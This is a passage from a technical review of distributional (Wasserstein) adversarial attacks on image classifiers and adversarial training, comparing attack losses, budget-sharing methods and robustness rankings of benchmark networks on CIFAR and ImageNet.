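An attacker whose budget is shared among images should use none of it on images that the network already misclassifies, but attacks that maximize cross-entropy tend to move those images farther than correctly classified ones. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. For $p = 2$, an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.1 therefore moves nine times as far in one step as an image whose correct class has a probability of 0.9.

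The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss from AutoAttack has a similar fault. On a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0 and reaches 0 at the decision boundary. For example, if the correct class has a score of 5 and the next two classes have 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5. On a misclassified image, the loss has no upper limit. If the correct class scores −7 and the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, the loss is 3, and the attacker can raise it further by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class.

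Bai and colleagues therefore use ReDLR, a rectified loss that replaces every positive value of DLR with zero. It equals DLR for correctly classified images and is zero for misclassified ones, so misclassified images have no gradient. The attack does not move those images further, and the rest of the budget goes to the other images.

The three losses were tested on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, about 60 for the $l_\infty$ norm and 19 for the $l_2$ norm. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

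| Norm and budget | AutoAttack, $p = \infty$ | Cross-entropy, $p = 2$ | DLR, $p = 2$ | ReDLR, $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$, 8/255 | 57.66 | 61.32 | 79.00 | 45.46 |
| $l_2$, 1/2 | 75.78 | 74.62 | 78.69 | 61.69 |

The ball for $p = 2$ contains every pointwise attack with the same budget, so robust accuracy for $p = 2$ cannot exceed the figures in the AutoAttack column. Three of the four results for cross-entropy and DLR exceed them, which means those attacks missed perturbations that AutoAttack found under the tighter pointwise constraint. Only ReDLR produces the large drop that the theory predicts, lowering accuracy by 12.2 points for $l_\infty$ and 14.1 for $l_2$.

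Even with ReDLR, W-PGD uses some of its budget on images that never reach the boundary, as in the earlier example of ten images. It computes its steps from gradients alone, without checking whether an image is too far from the boundary to be worth moving.

Bai and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 93.26% for the RobustBench network with the highest pointwise accuracy in this comparison.

| Budget, $l_\infty$ | Accuracy for $p = \infty$ | Accuracy for $p = 2$ |
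|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.72% | 82.88% |
| 4/255 | 84.90% | 73.95% |
| 8/255 | 70.69% | 55.17% |

The column for $p = \infty$ gives rough distances to misclassification. About 3.5% of all images lie within 2/255 of an error, another 4.8% within 4/255 and another 14.2% within 8/255. In units of 1/255, the budget of 8 for $p = 2$ allows an average squared movement of 64. Flipping all of these images uses at most

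$$0.035 \times 4 + 0.048 \times 16 + 0.142 \times 64 \approx 10.$$

An attacker with $p = 2$ can thus cause every error that the pointwise attacker causes and still have about 84% of the budget left. W-PGD uses the remaining budget to raise the error rate by only another 15.5 percentage points. That budget would change the predictions for 21% of the test set if enough images could be misclassified with perturbations of at most 16/255.

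### Changes in the ranking

The drop from $p = \infty$ to $p = 2$ is about 6 points for some networks and about 22 for others, which changes their ranking. RobustBench names each network after the first author and year of its paper. WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width.

| Network, $l_\infty$, 8/255 | AutoAttack, $p = \infty$ | W-PGD with ReDLR, $p = 2$ |
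|---|---|---|
| Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 70.69 | 55.17 |
| Rebuffi 2021, WRN-70-16, extra photographs | 66.58 | 47.97 |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-70-16, generated images | 66.11 | 59.34 |
| Gowal 2020, WRN-70-16, extra photographs | 65.88 | 50.55 |
| Gowal 2021, WRN-28-10, generated images | 63.44 | 54.95 |
| Sehwag 2021, ResNeSt-152 | 62.79 | 56.67 |

The 2020 Gowal network is 2.4 points ahead of the smaller 2021 network under the pointwise attack but 4.4 points behind it for $p = 2$. In these two pairs of papers, the networks trained on extra photographs drop more than those trained on generated images. But the Wang 2023 network was also trained on generated images and loses 15.5 points, so the type of extra data doesn't explain the pattern.

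The order also changes under the $l_2$ norm. At a budget of 1/2, the Rebuffi 2021 network with extra photographs falls from 82.32% to 63.43%, and a Sehwag 2021 network falls from 77.24% to 67.96%. (The preprint's appendix labels the table with these results as $l_\infty$ and prints its last budget as 1/8. Its rows are the $l_2$ networks, and their averages match the reported averages for a budget of 1/2.)

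These reversals may come from the networks or from the attack. If W-PGD comes closer to the worst case on one network than on another, it can reverse their ranking even though their true robust accuracies keep the original order. Deciding between these explanations requires a stronger attack.

### A search for nearby errors before the budget is divided

The Wasserstein distributional attack (WDA) of Le and colleagues first searches for misclassified points near each image and then selects which images to move, whereas W-PGD does both together.

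The search starts from a correctly classified image and considers the rival classes with the highest scores (three on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet). For each rival, it takes up to 16 steps of length $\delta/4$ in the direction that most increases the rival's score relative to that of the correct class. As soon as the classifier errs, the search halves the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times. At $\delta = 8/255$, this locates the boundary along that step to within about 0.00003. The search keeps the closest misclassified point over all rivals and records its distance from the original image.

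A linear program then divides the probability mass among the points found and the original images to maximize the share of errors without exceeding the budget. When the loss counts errors, this program is the fractional knapsack with measured distances instead of exact ones. For $p = \infty$, each image moves to an error within $\delta$ if the search has found one.

The second stage accepts points from any attack. Le and colleagues also tried it with W-PGD, two versions of PGD from AutoAttack and the minimum-margin attack, which is designed to reduce the correct class's lead over the other classes. They ran each attack at $\delta$ and $4\delta$, then moved the misclassified images closer to the originals by repeated halving. This helps because an attack that maximizes a loss within a fixed limit doesn't necessarily stop at the decision boundary. The halving lowered mean accuracy by 3 to 20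 percentage points for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$, depending on the attack and the data set.

The following table gives mean accuracies in percent under the $l_\infty$ norm for three sources of candidate points. The budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Data set | Exponent | W-PGD points | Minimum-margin points | New search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | $p = 1$ | 21.67 | 22.43 | 17.97 |
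| CIFAR-10, 10 networks | $p = 2$ | 33.63 | 36.91 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 networks | $p = 1$ | 3.87 | 2.43 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-100, 4 networks | $p = 2$ | 14.21 | 13.53 | 9.08 |
| ImageNet, 4 networks | $p = 1$ | 13.53 | 11.42 | 8.84 |
| ImageNet, 4 networks | $p = 2$ | 25.06 | 24.49 | 17.71 |

For $p = 2$, W-PGD without the second stage reduces average accuracy on the same ten CIFAR-10 networks to 45.6%. Refining its points and dividing the budget properly lowers this to 33.6%, and the new search lowers it by another 4 percentage points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from better use of points near those W-PGD already finds. One of the ten networks was trained without attacks and has zero accuracy in every case for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$. Excluding that network, the averages are 50.6% for W-PGD and 32.8% for the full two-stage attack.

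Individual networks can lose most of their accuracy. A small adversarially trained ImageNet network, a ResNet-18 with a clean accuracy of 52.92%, keeps 15.26% under W-PGD for $p = 2$ and 2.65% under the two-stage attack. Swin-L, a much larger transformer, has a clean accuracy of 78.62% and keeps 16.41% for $p = 1$.

For $p = 2$, the new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks (tied on the one trained without attacks), but for $p = \infty$ AutoAttack gave lower accuracy wherever the two were compared. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, AutoAttack left accuracy 3 percentage points lower than the new search did, but took 104 minutes instead of four. For $p = 1$, the W-PGD points reduced accuracy to zero on the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, while the new search left 2.03% and 1.30%. A likely reason is that the search found no error for some images within its 16 steps, and a larger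 budget does not help when an image has no candidate point. Pooling the points from several attacks could lower these accuracies but not raise them.

The search takes sixteen steps of $\delta/4$, so it cannot move an image further than $4\delta$, which is 32/255 on CIFAR-10. An attacker would have to move a typical photograph about four times as far to turn it uniformly grey. The low accuracies for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ therefore don't depend on images that have lost all their content, even though the ball permits such images.

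Le and colleagues, however, define inputs as arbitrary vectors, and their published search procedure has no step that clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. If their program has no such step either, some of the misclassified points are not valid images, and the reported accuracies may be slightly lower than they would be against an attacker who must produce valid images. Clipping the points and checking the predictions again would show whether this is the case.

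According to Le and colleagues, Bertolace and colleagues (2026) developed another approach, Partial Sinkhorn, an attack on an entropy-smoothed version of the problem where labels stay fixed and a $p = 1$ budget limits the movement.

### The ranking under the stronger attack

Seven of the CIFAR-10 networks allow a direct comparison. The column for $p = \infty$ gives the lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. The two-stage results use the new search.

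| Network | $p = \infty$ | W-PGD, $p = 2$ | Two-stage, $p = 2$ | Two-stage, $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson 2024, WRN-94-16 | 73.8 | 58.7 | 42.6 | 28.5 |
| Bartoldson 2024, WRN-82-8 | 71.7 | 56.8 | 39.5 | 25.7 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-70-16 | 70.8 | 55.6 | 38.3 | 24.9 |
| Cui 2023, WRN-28-10 | 67.8 | 51.0 | 35.2 | 22.1 |
| Wang 2023, WRN-28-10 | 67.5 | 52.3 | 34.7 | 21.7 |
| Xu 2023, WRN-28-10 | 65.8 | 52.4 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
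| Sehwag 2022, ResNet-18 | 55.5 | 46.7 | 25.2 | 12.9 |

W-PGD overestimates the accuracy of these networks by different amounts, from at least 11.6 points for Xu 2023 to at least 21.5 for the ResNet-18. Under W-PGD, the smaller Bartoldson network is 4.4 points more accurate than Xu 2023, but under the two-stage attack it is 1.3 points less accurate. The two Gowal networks also differ by 4.4 points under W-PGD, so the reversal between them could disappear under a stronger attack. Le and colleagues did not test those two networks.

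Xu 2023 still provides evidence that the exponent can change the ranking of networks. It has the lowest pointwise accuracy of the three WRN-28-10 networks but the highest accuracy for $p = 2$, whichever attack supplies the candidate points. The size of its lead is less certain, because the new search misses more nearby errors on this network than on the others. For $p = \infty$, the search gives an accuracy of 72.1%, which is 6.3 percentage points higher than the best attack gives, while the gap for the other six networks is two to three points. The accuracies for Xu 2023 at $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ may therefore be too high.

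The other six networks rank in nearly the same order in every column, and their pointwise accuracy also predicts the size of the drop well. For the larger Wang 2023 network, the formula that assumes a constant density of distances predicts accuracies of 40.0% for $p = 2$ and 26.3% for $p = 1$, and the two-stage attack reduced accuracy to 38.3% and 24.9%. For the smaller one, the formula predicts 35.2% and 21.8%, and the attack reduced accuracy to 34.7% and 21.7%.

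Such close agreement is partly luck, because the density isn't constant. The larger Wang 2023 network loses 3.5 points at a pointwise budget of 2/255, so a constant density would imply a loss of about 14 points at 8/255, but the measured loss is 22.6 points. If the density continues to rise beyond 8/255, the true accuracies for $p = 1$ and $p = 2$ are lower than both the prediction and the attack results.

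### Training with an adjustable penalty

In the early MNIST experiment, distributional training had no clear advantage over pointwise training. *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2022) extended the distributional approach to the training methods then in use. One of them, TRADES, penalizes the difference between the network's predictions on an original image and on its perturbed copy. Another, MART, gives this penalty more weight when the network assigns the correct class a low probability.

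These losses depend on both the original and the perturbed image, while the usual worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball depends only on the perturbed image. Bui and colleagues solve this by using two copies of each image and assigning an infinite transport cost to any change in the second. The loss can then compare the two copies, and bounding how far each image's first copy can move gives the original methods as special cases.

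During training, the transport cost grows in proportion to distance up to the usual limit and much more steeply beyond it. As in the method of Sinha and colleagues, the attacker incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, but here $\lambda$ changes during training. The program lowers $\lambda$ if the images in a batch have moved less than the budget on average and raises it if they have moved more. The images therefore share a budget, and the right $\lambda$ does not have to be guessed in advance.

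Against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, the distributional versions raised accuracy from 42.5% to 44.8% for ordinary adversarial training, from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES and from 48.2% to 49.1% for MART. The gains on CIFAR-100 were between 1.1 and 3.7 points. On MNIST, the differences were much larger when the test attack exceeded the training limit of 0.3. At 0.4, accuracy was 0.6% for TRADES and 94.5% for its distributional version, probably in part because the soft limit had exposed the network to larger perturbations during training.

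All of these tests limit each image's perturbation separately. They suggest that shifting some budget between images during training can help against pointwise attacks, but they do not measure robustness to an attacker who shares one budget across images. The steep penalty beyond the limit also keeps the training attack fairly close to a pointwise one.

### Fine-tuning for p = 2

*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), by the group behind W-PGD, reports training and testing for $p = 2$. The group fine-tuned five networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, using up to 20 passes through the data. This takes little compute compared with the original training, which for the Wang 2023 network was 2,400 passes with 20 million generated images.

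Training uses the TRADES objective but replaces the pointwise attacker with one with $p = 2$, under the $l_\infty$ norm and with $\delta = 8/255$. A 20-step W-PGD attack with ReDLR produces the perturbed images, and the parameter update then uses cross-entropy. ReDLR would not work for the update because it is flat on misclassified images, so it provides no gradient for correcting those errors.

Attacking the whole training set after every update would be too slow, so the program uses the batch budgets described earlier. For a batch $B$ of 512 images, the budget is $\delta_B = \delta\,\Upsilon_B/\Upsilon$, where $\Upsilon_B$ is the root mean square of the batch's gradient norms. Before each batch, the program estimates $\Upsilon$ from a random tenth of the training images and can average this with earlier estimates. The best run for each network used only the newest estimate, although averaging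 did better in some other runs.

In the group's tests on the five original networks, this batch-wise attack was weaker than the full one. It left accuracy 6.4 and 7.3 points higher on the two networks whose earlier training had used only CIFAR-10, and 0.03 to 3.1 points higher on the other three. It was still much stronger than the pointwise attack on all five.

To reduce overfitting, the group either reset the last layer to random values and trained only that layer, or added a little noise to all parameters and trained the whole network. They held back 10,000 of the 50,000 training images to choose the best pass. The table shows each network's best result, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

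| Network | Clean | $p = \infty$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang 2019 | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee 2024 | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal 2020 | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui 2023 | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
| Wang 2023 | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy for $p = 2$ rose on all five networks, by 1.15 to 9.66 points. Pointwise accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points on the two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points on the three that had used additional data. The group suggests that fine-tuning on the original 50,000 images made these three lose some of the pointwise robustness they had gained from much larger data sets. Clean accuracy fell on all five networks, by about 1 point on three and by more than 3 on Gowal 2020 and Cui 2023.

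The results also depend on the training settings. The group tried eight combinations of learning rate, averaging and trained layers for at least four of the networks. On Zhang 2019, training the whole network helped in all four runs, but training only the last layer lowered accuracy for $p = 2$ in all four. On Gowal 2020, only one of the eight runs improved on the original network, and some lost more than 10 points. The published comparison of these runs uses test accuracies, and choosing the best of eight on that basis makes the smallest gain, 1.15 points, hard to distinguish from chance.

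The weakest part of the study is its evaluation. All the accuracies in the table come from 20-step attacks, which fool the networks less often than stronger attacks do. Earlier results from Bai and colleagues include AutoAttack accuracies for three of the original networks. These are 53.08% for Zhang 2019, 62.80% for Gowal 2020 and 67.31% for Wang 2023, which is 3.3 to 4.0 points below the 20-step figures. The differences are larger than the pointwise gains of 2 to 3 points, so the gains need to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

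For $p = 2$, extending W-PGD from 20 to 50 steps lowers the accuracy of Zhang 2019 by 2.9 points and that of Gowal 2020 by 2.5, but barely changes that of Wang 2023. More steps do not correct the attack's poor division of the budget. The two-stage attack reduces the original Wang 2023 network's accuracy to 34.7%, compared with the 52.14% reported before fine-tuning. This 17-point difference is far larger than any gain in the table.

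The fine-tuned networks may still be more robust than the originals, since a weak attack can rank two versions of the same network correctly. But they were trained and tested against the same attack, W-PGD. Their measured robustness could have improved because training changed the gradients that W-PGD uses to divide its budget, without increasing the distance from images to the decision boundary. Running the two-stage attack on both versions of each network would distinguish between these possibilities, because it measures distances to errors directly.

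The group also proposes an objective that combines the ordinary loss with two penalties, one for $p = 2$ and one for $p = \infty$. Training from scratch with this objective might preserve pointwise robustness in the networks that lost some of it. They did not try it because of the computation required and the need to balance the two penalties.
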